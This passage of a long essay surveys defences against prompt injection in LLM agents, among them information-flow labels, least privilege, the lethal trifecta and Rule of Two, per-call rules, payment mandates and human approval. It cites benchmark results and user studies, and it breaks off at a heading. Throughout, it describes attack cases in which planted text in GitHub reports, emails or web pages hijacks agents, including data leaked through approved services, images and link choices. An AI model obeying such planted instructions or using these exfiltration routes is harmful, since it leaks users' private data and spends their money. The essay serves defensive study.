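The definition's main limitation is that it keeps the sequence of calls fixed, although a secret can also affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the company's confidential results and, if profits have risen, to search the web for a restaurant. The search contains no confidential text, but anyone who sees it and knows about the request learns that profits have risen. Denning called this an implicit flow. Her example was a program that sets b to 0 if a equals 0. If b started at some other value, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even when the program skipped the assignment. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover implicit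 flows or side channels such as the timing of network traffic.

A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out implicit flows too. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for their agent because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. This seems reasonable for most offices. Extracting a customer list through an agent's choice of tools would be slow and conspicuous, although a short password or a single damaging fact would be easier to extract.

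Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL mishandles implicit flows because it raises a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a new value. If a secret causes the program to skip the assignment, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now depends on the secret. Computer scientists had described this error in the 1970s.

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step updates it. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those in which a model writes and runs new code, and checked the proof by computer. This means that secrets cannot change the probabilities of what an unauthorised observer sees, though the observer might still learn something from whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks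 on a set of banking tasks. The two failures don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because an attack may succeed through a data flow that the policy allows.

These guarantees depend on correct labels and a check on every way data can leave the system. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, checks tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in such an answer. The design also allows checks on answers, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. This might not have stopped EchoLeak, because the image came from an approved Microsoft service that passed the request on. The policy would have had to classify that service as public too.

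### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how many tasks an agent completes and how often planted instructions succeed. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal for the same account and used the attack that worked best against their model, GPT-4o. The attacker knew which tools the agent had.

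| Agent | Successful attacks without policy checks | Successful attacks with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Basic agent that first discards tools it seems not to need | 20 | Not tested |
| Agent that hides untrusted results and cannot reveal them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the agents. Without them, FIDES did no better than an agent that only discarded unnecessary tools, because its main model can reveal a hidden email and nothing then prevents it from acting on what it reads. Hiding everything permanently also stopped every attack, but an agent that can never read an email is of limited use.

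The basic agent with checks was as secure as FIDES with checks. The hidden variables therefore mostly help the agent complete more of its tasks, by keeping the context trusted for longer.

The zeros depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded 3 successes against FIDES with checks and 20 against the basic agent with checks. Costa and colleagues examined these cases by hand and reclassified all of them. In some, AgentDojo had counted the attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call. In others, the policy allowed the action by design, such as sending a Slack message that contained no web address and revealed nothing confidential. The rest changed the wording of some text without changing what the agent did or leaking anything. Excluding these is fair in a test of whether the policies work, but a user who received a doctored summary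 might still consider the attack successful.

The labels in the test were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could enter through a field labeled trusted. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must work out which of its data an outsider could have written. The result is strong evidence that the checks work as they should in theory when the labels are right, but it is little help in estimating how often the labels will be right.

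### First products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger files a report containing a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. In the worst case, the main model reads the report and follows the instruction. It can read the file, but doing so marks the context as private, and the code then blocks the comment because the tool for posting comments accepts only public data. An instruction to alter a file also fails, because the tool for writing files does not accept untrusted data.

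A developer can set the system to ask for a person's approval when it blocks a call. The request can name the tool the agent tried to use and the label that caused the block, which gives the person more information than an ordinary permission prompt. Kolluri and colleagues build on this with PRUDENTIA, an agent that uses the policies to plan its work so that it needs fewer approvals.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental checks to Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a text terminal. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its site can now label its results. Files and reports from public projects count as untrusted and public, and those from private projects as trusted and private. For unlabelled tools, Microsoft suggests making cautious guesses from the descriptions that many tools already carry. For example, results from a tool that reaches the open internet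 would count as untrusted, and results from one that requires a login would count as private.

Long tasks remain difficult. In Agent Framework, once an untrusted report enters the context, everything after it counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case called label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each source influenced a result, and trusting documentation more when its author has signed it cryptographically. With signed documentation, an agent could follow a software maker's real instructions but not forged ones.

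The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that hidden variables reduce the problem but slow agents down, because each question to an isolated model takes another step. It calls for lighter tracking methods and clear principles for when it is safe to relax a label.

One way to relax the rules is to use labels to decide what needs a closer look. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that tracks which private records an agent has read and gives those records and the outgoing message to a checker. By comparing them, the checker may detect a paraphrase or coded reference that an ordinary filter would miss. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could itself reveal private information. This would let an agent that has read a confidential file still send a harmless message. But the checker works from a written prompt, as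 a language model does, so a determined attacker might find wording that gets past it.

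## The case for limiting what an agent is able to do

Information-flow control lets an agent keep broad access but restricts what it may do with the information it reads. Other security engineers would cut the access itself. They assume that an attacker will eventually take over any agent that reads text from strangers, so they try to ensure that a hijacked agent can do little harm.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the usual reason for limiting what an agent can do. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, in a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison replied in *30 posts tagged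 “lethal-trifecta”* that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Meanwhile, he would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, a program should have only the access its current task needs. Narisetty and colleagues apply three more of these principles to agents: check every access, refuse any that isn't explicitly allowed, and keep the checking code small.

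Office agents mostly violate least privilege. An agent that summarises one project's emails for a manager needs to read those emails and write to one person. But it can usually read the whole mailbox and write to anybody, because it has all the access of the worker using it, whatever she asks it to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone authorised.

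Norm Hardy described the resulting danger in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its own permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

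The remedy he favoured, capabilities, goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one resource and grants particular uses of it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for her output file instead of the file's name. She cannot give it a token for the billing file because she does not have one. The compiler saves her output with her token and its statistics with its own, so it never uses its own authority to write to a file she chose.

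A planted email plays the same role as the file name in Hardy's story, because the attacker uses the worker's agent to reach mail that the attacker cannot read directly. SalesBleed is an even closer match, because a stranger's entry in a contact form led a company's agent to use the company's access to its customer accounts. If the agent had held a capability only for the record it was processing, the stranger could have stolen little beyond what they had typed into the form. However, a sales agent that can't look up other customers is less useful.

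A language model is just as easy to confuse when its access is granted through capabilities. Hardy's compiler could reserve each capability for one purpose, but a model that holds one capability for the mailbox and another for outgoing mail may follow planted instructions to combine them in any way. Capabilities therefore have to be narrow enough that any combination of them is tolerable, and something other than the model has to issue them.

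### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most people who connect tools to an agent will never write a formal policy, so two rules of thumb have become popular. Willison published his in June 2025. He calls the following combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An agent that can read private data, read content from strangers, and send information out can steal data for an attacker, so Willison advises users never to combine these three abilities. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, particularly worries him because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers. A vendor can fix its own product but cannot protect a user who creates the dangerous combination herself. Sometimes a single tool provides all three abilities,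 as with a GitHub connector that could read reports anyone may file, read private code, and publish text where outsiders could see it.

Meta published a similar rule on 31 October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
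- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

A session here means one context, so an agent that starts afresh no longer has the attacker's text in front of it.

Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly in the last property. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, while a hijacked agent can also delete files or spend money. Meta's rule covers these actions too, because they change state.

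Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The table applies both rules to it. The version that can delete mail but not send it is not one of Meta's examples. It is included because it is the one on which the rules disagree.

| Version of the email agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, writes to anyone | All three properties | All three properties |
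| Reads all mail, deletes messages, sends nothing out | Two: stolen data has no way out | All three properties |
| Reads all mail, writes only to trusted recipients | Two | Two (A and B) |
| Reads mail only from trusted senders, writes to anyone | Two | Two (B and C) |
| Works in a test mailbox with no real mail, writes to anyone | Two | Two (A and C) |

An attacker could make the second agent destroy every message in the mailbox, which the trifecta does not address. The last agent passes both tests, yet an attacker could use it to send spam. Willison noticed this gap soon after praising Meta's rule, and added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* objecting that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together even without access to anything private. He admitted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

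Counting properties also hides how much a design has restricted each one. An agent that writes only to trusted recipients can still communicate, and Meta says that it lacks [C] only because the attacker is presumably not among the recipients. An agent that reads messages only from trusted senders will still read a stranger's message if a colleague forwards it. Both rules are better for finding dangerous access in a design than for certifying that the design is safe.

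### When an agent needs all three

Some jobs seem to require all three of Meta's properties. Meta first suggests splitting the job into stages. For example, an agent could search the open web without any private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. The agent must not switch back, since text from the web stays in its context.

If the job can't be divided, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's personal details. The assistant would ask her to confirm every reservation or deposit. It would visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it had composed itself, because those could contain her details.

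The Rule of Two correctly identifies an always-on email assistant as dangerous, but its developer is left relying on human approval, which is unsatisfying for an agent that works while its user is asleep. Meta concedes that human approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for background processes, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. Meta still prefers ordinary software controls and human approval for now, and it is researching agents that supervise other agents.

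Meta now sells an assistant of this type, called Muse. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200. An agent that reads email, holds logins and buys things has all three properties, so by Meta's own rule it needs approval or an equally reliable check on what it buys.

### Rules for each tool call

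*Progent* (2025) describes software that enforces least privilege every time an agent calls a tool. A developer can wrap the agent's tools in code that checks each call against a list of rules before running it. The software can also sit between an existing agent and its model, so the developer does not have to rewrite the agent.

Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. For the project summary, the rules might allow any mailbox search but only emails to the worker's manager. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose an email to an outside address, ordinary code refuses the call because the recipient doesn't match. The rules can also specify what happens after a refusal.

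Unlike labels, rules on recipients do not depend on what the agent has read. They let the summary through even when the search results include a stranger's email, which was enough to stop a basic agent with labels from sending it. But they would also let a hijacked agent send the manager a confidential message that she has no right to see, unless the developer had anticipated this and prevented it.

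Writing rules for every possible request is impractical, so Progent can have a language model draft them from the user's request at the start of the task, before the agent has read anything from outside. For a request such as "send the report to the address in the client's email", the agent must read the email to learn the permitted recipient, so Progent asks a model after a tool call whether the rules need updating. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a planted instruction in the tool's result may then lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent would still check each call deterministically, but it might be enforcing the wrong rule.

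According to Narisetty and colleagues, the Progent paper reports that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and their independent test also found a large drop. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These reductions are impressive for a defense that can wrap an unmodified agent, but they depend heavily on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing those rules by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding mistakes. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not detect data leaving in the text of an answer, as in EchoLeak.

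### Grants drawn from the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines a capability with a record of where data came from. The system turns the user's request into a grant limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry date. It reads only the channel that carries the authenticated request. Nothing the model writes can create or widen a grant, which avoids the weakness in Progent's updates.

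Before each tool call, PACE freezes the arguments so that nothing can change them after the check. It then lists the concrete effects of the call, such as a message to a particular address. One check compares these effects with the grant. Another follows a graph of the agent's earlier steps to determine whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced an unsafe action. If so, PACE looks for the smallest intervention that would break the path, which is usually to block the call.

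Li and colleagues prove that reviewing each tool before installation is sometimes not enough, which is a reason to keep checking at this late stage. Their example is an add-on whose code always sends an email, with written directions for what the model should put in it. One version of the directions calls for a harmless template, and another calls for a password. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code must reach the same verdict on both. If the reviewer may never approve a leaking add-on, the harmless version has to stay under supervision too. The same reasoning helps explain why consent at installation did little to settle the dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions.

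Li and colleagues made 79 comparisons of attack success across eight benchmarks and three families of models. PACE had the lowest rate in 62 of them and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents lost at most three percentage points on ordinary tasks. The researchers also switched off parts of the system in 1,167 paired cases and found that most of the security came from comparing effects with the grant. This is some evidence that, at least on these benchmarks, an agent's authority matters more than the history of its data.

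However, PACE's proofs do not cover the version that was tested. If the user's grant allowed a call, that version could let it go ahead even after the path check had proposed blocking it. It could also alter a call without checking it again. An attacker who adapted to PACE failed on all 30 targets outside the user's grant, but a sample that small rules out only success rates above roughly 10%. PACE also recognises secrets only in a limited set of encodings, so a paraphrased or translated secret can get past that part of the check.

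### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

Rules for individual tools leave gaps when an agent has a very general tool, such as one that runs commands. By default, Google's coding application Antigravity refused to open files that a project had marked to be ignored, but in November 2025 the security company PromptArmor found that a hijacked agent could read them by running a command.

A sandbox avoids this problem by restricting everything that runs inside it. The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and network connections the agent can access, whichever tool it uses. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that has to visit arbitrary websites. Its browser runs in a sandbox where the user is not signed in to anything, so there are no accounts for a malicious page to misuse. A sandbox is still software and can have vulnerabilities, as one of the ReLeak attacks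 showed.

If an agent must hold credentials, the owner can make them less valuable to a thief. Willison recommends giving programming agents keys only to test accounts with strict spending limits.

Willison thinks outgoing connections are generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, because an agent can often do its work without contacting unfamiliar sites. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could send private data to an attacker. OpenAI says the setting does not keep planted instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, and that they could still make an answer wrong. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends Lockdown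 Mode for people at elevated risk, and says it is not meant for everyone because it reduces functionality.

Choosing which connections to allow is the hard part. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only listed sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that a hijacked agent could send files to an attacker's account on that service. Antigravity's list included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. In both cases, the stolen data left through an approved site, without bypassing the list.

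A narrower rule can also fail. Claude's tool for reading web pages opened only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which prevented Claude from composing an address that contained the user's data. The tool made an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul exploited this exception with a site full of links, because the agent's choice of link revealed information. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception.

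### Agents with narrower jobs

Developers can also build limits into an agent's design. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, therefore proposes six patterns for agents that do less (summarised in Willison, 2025, under the same title). All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

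The most restrictive pattern is the action selector. The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results, so text in those results cannot hijack the agent. Such an agent might open the right page for a customer, but it cannot read an email.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside text. If it is asked to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can alter the text of the email but cannot change the recipient. The pattern works well for the project summary, but not for a task whose next step depends on the contents of an email.

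The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model. If the task is to collect this month's invoices for the accounts department, each model reads one file and answers only whether it is relevant, and ordinary code gathers the files marked relevant. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect the answer for any other file or redirect the collection.

Context minimisation removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds a demand for a huge discount, the agent turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words. The model that writes the reply receives only the prices. The two remaining patterns are Willison's own two-model arrangement and the planned programs of CaMeL.

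The paper applies the patterns to ten kinds of agent. For an agent that writes software, the safest design has an isolated model convert outside documentation into a strict format, with names of no more than 30 characters. The programming agent then doesn't receive any of the explanations and examples that make documentation helpful. Even so, Willison suspects that a creative attacker could fit something harmful into 30 characters.

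### Payment mandates

Payments are a good place to test advance consent, because a purchase has a price, a seller and a date that ordinary software can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let shops verify that a customer had authorised her agent's purchase. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported in April that Google had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure sign-in. The published specification is version 0.2, and its details may change because a FIDO Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as one basis for new specifications.

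AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. The user approves the finished basket if she is present, or approves conditions if she will be away. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts the conditions for a purchase. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the user and obtains her consent, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed mandate contains the conditions and the agent's public key, so another program cannot use it. When the agent later finds a matching offer, it signs the specific purchase with its own key and presents this along with the mandate. The shop checks the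 goods against the conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must run their checks in deterministic code and refuse the purchase if any condition fails.

A mandate of this kind is nearly a capability in the 1966 sense, because it cannot be forged and gives one agent limited power to buy particular things. The checks also run on other companies' computers, so hijacking the agent gives an attacker no control over the checks.

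#### How much a hijacked agent could lose

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that a user can set, including a maximum for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees, how often the agent may pay, and an expiry date. Suppose an office manager lets an agent reorder printer supplies on these terms:

- at most $100 per payment and $300 in total
- only two named suppliers
- no more than one payment a week
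- expiry after 30 days

Five weekly payments fit into 30 days. If an attacker hijacks the agent at once, the most it can spend is

min($300, 5 × $100) = $300.

If the attack comes on day 20, after the agent has properly spent $180, two payments remain. The attacker can then cause a further loss of min($120, 2 × $100) = $120. After day 30 the attacker can cause no further loss, even if nobody has noticed the hijacking. An agent that simply held a company card with a $10,000 limit could lose all $10,000.

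The payee list matters at least as much as the cap. An attacker who is not one of the two suppliers cannot collect anything and can only waste the manager's money on ink that she may be able to return. A dishonest supplier on the list could collect the whole $300 by overcharging. A checkout mandate that names the acceptable products would restrict the agent further. AP2's sample payment mandate allows up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour.

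This calculation holds only if the company checking the payments keeps an accurate running total. It also covers only one mandate, so ten would put $3,000 at risk. Even with a modest limit for each customer, an attacker whose shop is on many people's lists could take $3 million by hijacking 10,000 agents.

An attacker who has already hijacked the agent can also tamper with the mandate, because the agent drafts it. The user then has to notice a strange payee or an inflated limit on the screen. She has a fair chance of noticing, since she has just asked for the purchase and has only a few terms to read. A shop that is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm.

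Card companies are still working out how to share this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, is developing a way for everyone involved in a card payment to see what the customer authorised. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still has to establish open standards for verified consent and spending limits.

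### Harm within the limits

An attacker can also do damage without exceeding any limit. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. In May 2026 researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the messages. OpenAI's automated attacker got a vending-machine agent to slash its prices, and an agent that runs a shop presumably needs to set prices.

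Supporters of least privilege can partly answer this by narrowing the permission. The vending-machine agent could have a minimum price for each item, and messages to the user could be limited to plain text. Limits on single actions also need limits on totals. If a support agent can refund up to $50 without approval, an attacker who files 1,000 tickets can collect $50,000. A daily cap of $2,000 on all refunds would prevent most of that loss, but honest customers would have to wait for refunds on days when an attacker had used up the cap.

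Tighter permissions help only against misuses that someone has foreseen. Limiting risk is also harder with private data than with money. A company can decide to risk $300, but it can't easily set a similar limit on a leak, because a single leaked file may be the only one that mattered and nobody can undo the leak. The closest equivalent to a spending cap is to give the agent only the files it needs for the task, and to choose them before it reads anything a stranger wrote.

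## The case for keeping human approval, but asking less often

A rule written in advance cannot settle some questions. For example, only a worker knows whether she wants her agent to do what an outsider's email asks. The fourth position on replacing the human check has a person decide such cases and lets ordinary code decide the rest. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft, several of whom also built FIDES, give the fullest statement of this position.

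### Counting the approvals a defence saves

Strict defences appear to make agents less useful in most published tests. Agents with label checks have completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected ones. Kolluri and colleagues object that these tests treat the two kinds of agent differently. The strict agent gets no human help, so a blocked call can make it fail the task, while the unprotected agent runs every call as if somebody had approved it. Few careful companies would allow that. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads files on its own inside the Visual Studio Code editor but asks the user before most other tool calls. If a person would otherwise have to approve every consequential action, the benefit of a defence is the number of approval requests it makes unnecessary.

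The paper proposes two measures. Take n tasks, let C be the set that the agent completes, and let v(i) be the number of times it has to ask a person during task i. The first measure is the total number of requests on completed tasks:

approval load = Σ v(i), summed over every i in C.

The second is the task completion rate with at most k requests per task:

TCR@k = (number of tasks in C with v(i) ≤ k) ÷ n.

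Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 10 approval requests, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 11, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@10 is 75%. TCR@0 is the completion rate when the agent works entirely alone, and TCR@∞ is the rate when the user will answer any number of requests.

Failed tasks don't count towards the load because the agents in the experiments mostly failed by repeating blocked calls, which a real user would soon have stopped. But an agent can therefore lower its load by completing fewer tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

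Neither measure covers every reason for asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. The checks don't detect when a model has misread a request, and a company may want a person to sign off on some decisions for legal or ethical reasons.

### How PRUDENTIA plans around the rules

FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model but doesn't give the model a way to know which tools need a trusted context. The model may therefore open an email it had no need to read, after which every consequential call requires approval. PRUDENTIA runs on top of FIDES and adds each tool's policy to the tool's description. It also adds an explanation of how opening a hidden email will affect the context to the model's instructions. Before opening one, the model has to call a planning tool and write down why it must open the email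 and which calls it expects to make afterwards. PRUDENTIA doesn't change the code that checks tool calls, so a poor plan leads to extra approval requests but doesn't weaken the checks.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, rather than approve a single action. Endorsing the data means vouching for it, so the agent can read it and still act in a trusted context.

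The paper's example is a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If she endorses the email first, she answers one question and the agent completes all ten items. In the four-task example above, this would cut the approval load from 11 to 2 and raise TCR@1 from 50% to 75%.

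Endorsement saves requests only when more than one consequential call will follow, because it takes one request in total, while approval takes one per call. The model is therefore instructed to seek endorsement only when it expects more than one such call. In a published run, the user asked about her appointments and wanted a password-reset link from a recent email. Neither task needed a consequential call, so PRUDENTIA opened the text without endorsement and finished without asking her anything.

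The number of requests also doesn't measure whether the agent chose well. In that run, the search for the link returned two emails, one from the service's support address and another from an AOL account with a similar name. The agent took the link from the first. If it had used the second, it could have given the user a stranger's link and still had a perfect score of zero requests.

In PRUDENTIA, endorsement has no equivalent for secrecy. Whether a private document may be shared depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have the user approve individual messages rather than declare the document public.

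### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, running each experiment five times. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential call. The second adds labels and asks only when a call breaks a policy. The other two, FIDES and PRUDENTIA, use the same policies. Each cell gives the approval load, followed by the share of tasks completed without an approval request.

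| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4; 28.0% | 39.4; 38.4% | 7.8; 50.3% | 23.8; 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 24.3% | 32.4; 35.5% | 18.8; 50.1% | 16.4; 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6; 32.8% | 34.6; 42.5% | 36.8; 53.2% | 19.2; 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0; 35.1% | 40.4; 43.4% | 41.3; 57.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With o3-mini, labels alone cut approval requests by a factor of about 1.5, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. PRUDENTIA's headline gains over FIDES come from two different models. It made 1.9 times fewer requests with o4-mini, and the share of tasks it completed without a request was nine percentage points higher with o3-mini.

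The full results, in an appendix, are more mixed than the headline results. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approval requests as FIDES and completed 15.6 percentage points more of the tasks without asking. With GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, FIDES did better on both measures, although it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (56.3% against 61.4%). Weaker models evidently lack the skill to plan around a policy. All four models tested are now old, and I expect current ones to perform more like GPT-5.

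WASP tests browser agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the attacker hides instructions in the page. Across four models, the basic agent asked for an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, and the attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. PRUDENTIA asked for none and resisted every attack. It also completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, apparently because the planted text no longer distracted it. FIDES got similar results. But an agent can upvote a post without reading it, so these tasks never require untrusted text to influence a decision.

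A harder browser test suggests that zero approvals is unusual. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) applied the same measures to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 56 tasks across 28 linked websites. Its agent needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, while PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 needed roughly one for every eleven completed tasks on AgentDojo. The two tests differ in both tasks and tools. An email tool does one thing, but a browser click may follow a link or delete an account, so SPIDES has to treat any click on a site where the user may have an account as consequential.

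### When the person gives the wrong answer

Both sets of experiments assume an ideal user who grants every legitimate request and stops every attack. But a mistaken endorsement can do much more damage than a mistaken approval.

Suppose the email with the to-do list has an eleventh item, telling the agent to send a confidential file to an outside address. Separate approvals would show the user a request that names the address, whereas endorsement requires her to notice the item while judging the email as a whole. If she misses it, the context stays trusted, and the agent may use any tool that requires a trusted context. The secrecy rule doesn't block the message either, because an outgoing message has to satisfy only one of the two policies.

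Separate approvals have a weakness of their own, which is that they give an attacker several chances. If a user misses a malicious request with probability p, and any one of m planted actions would be enough, the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m,

assuming her answers are independent. With p at 25%, a single endorsement fails 25% of the time, while three separate approvals let at least one action through 58% of the time. A user who caught the first would probably stop the agent, so the real gap is smaller. Endorsement may well fail less often, then, but each failure is worse.

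What the user sees strongly affects p. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the file contains raw invoice rows.

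With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the tool's exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth display contained the same facts as the log but put the combined effect into one statement, and reviewers who used it approved 24.2%. This last improvement could be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The overall improvement was large, but the median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds. The extra time is easier to accept if the agent seldom asks. Labels already record where data came from, which is much of the information a better prompt needs, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.

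The evidence is mixed on whether people examine requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, but in another experiment the people who received fewer prompts did worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

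The rules themselves did little harm. People chose "ask" for 81% of them, but then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the matter. The result needs some caution, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the standing-rules group, and because the overreach was mild. It included $12 travel insurance and a call to confirm a flight, which some people may have welcomed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people make better decisions when they are asked less often.

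#### Narrower endorsements

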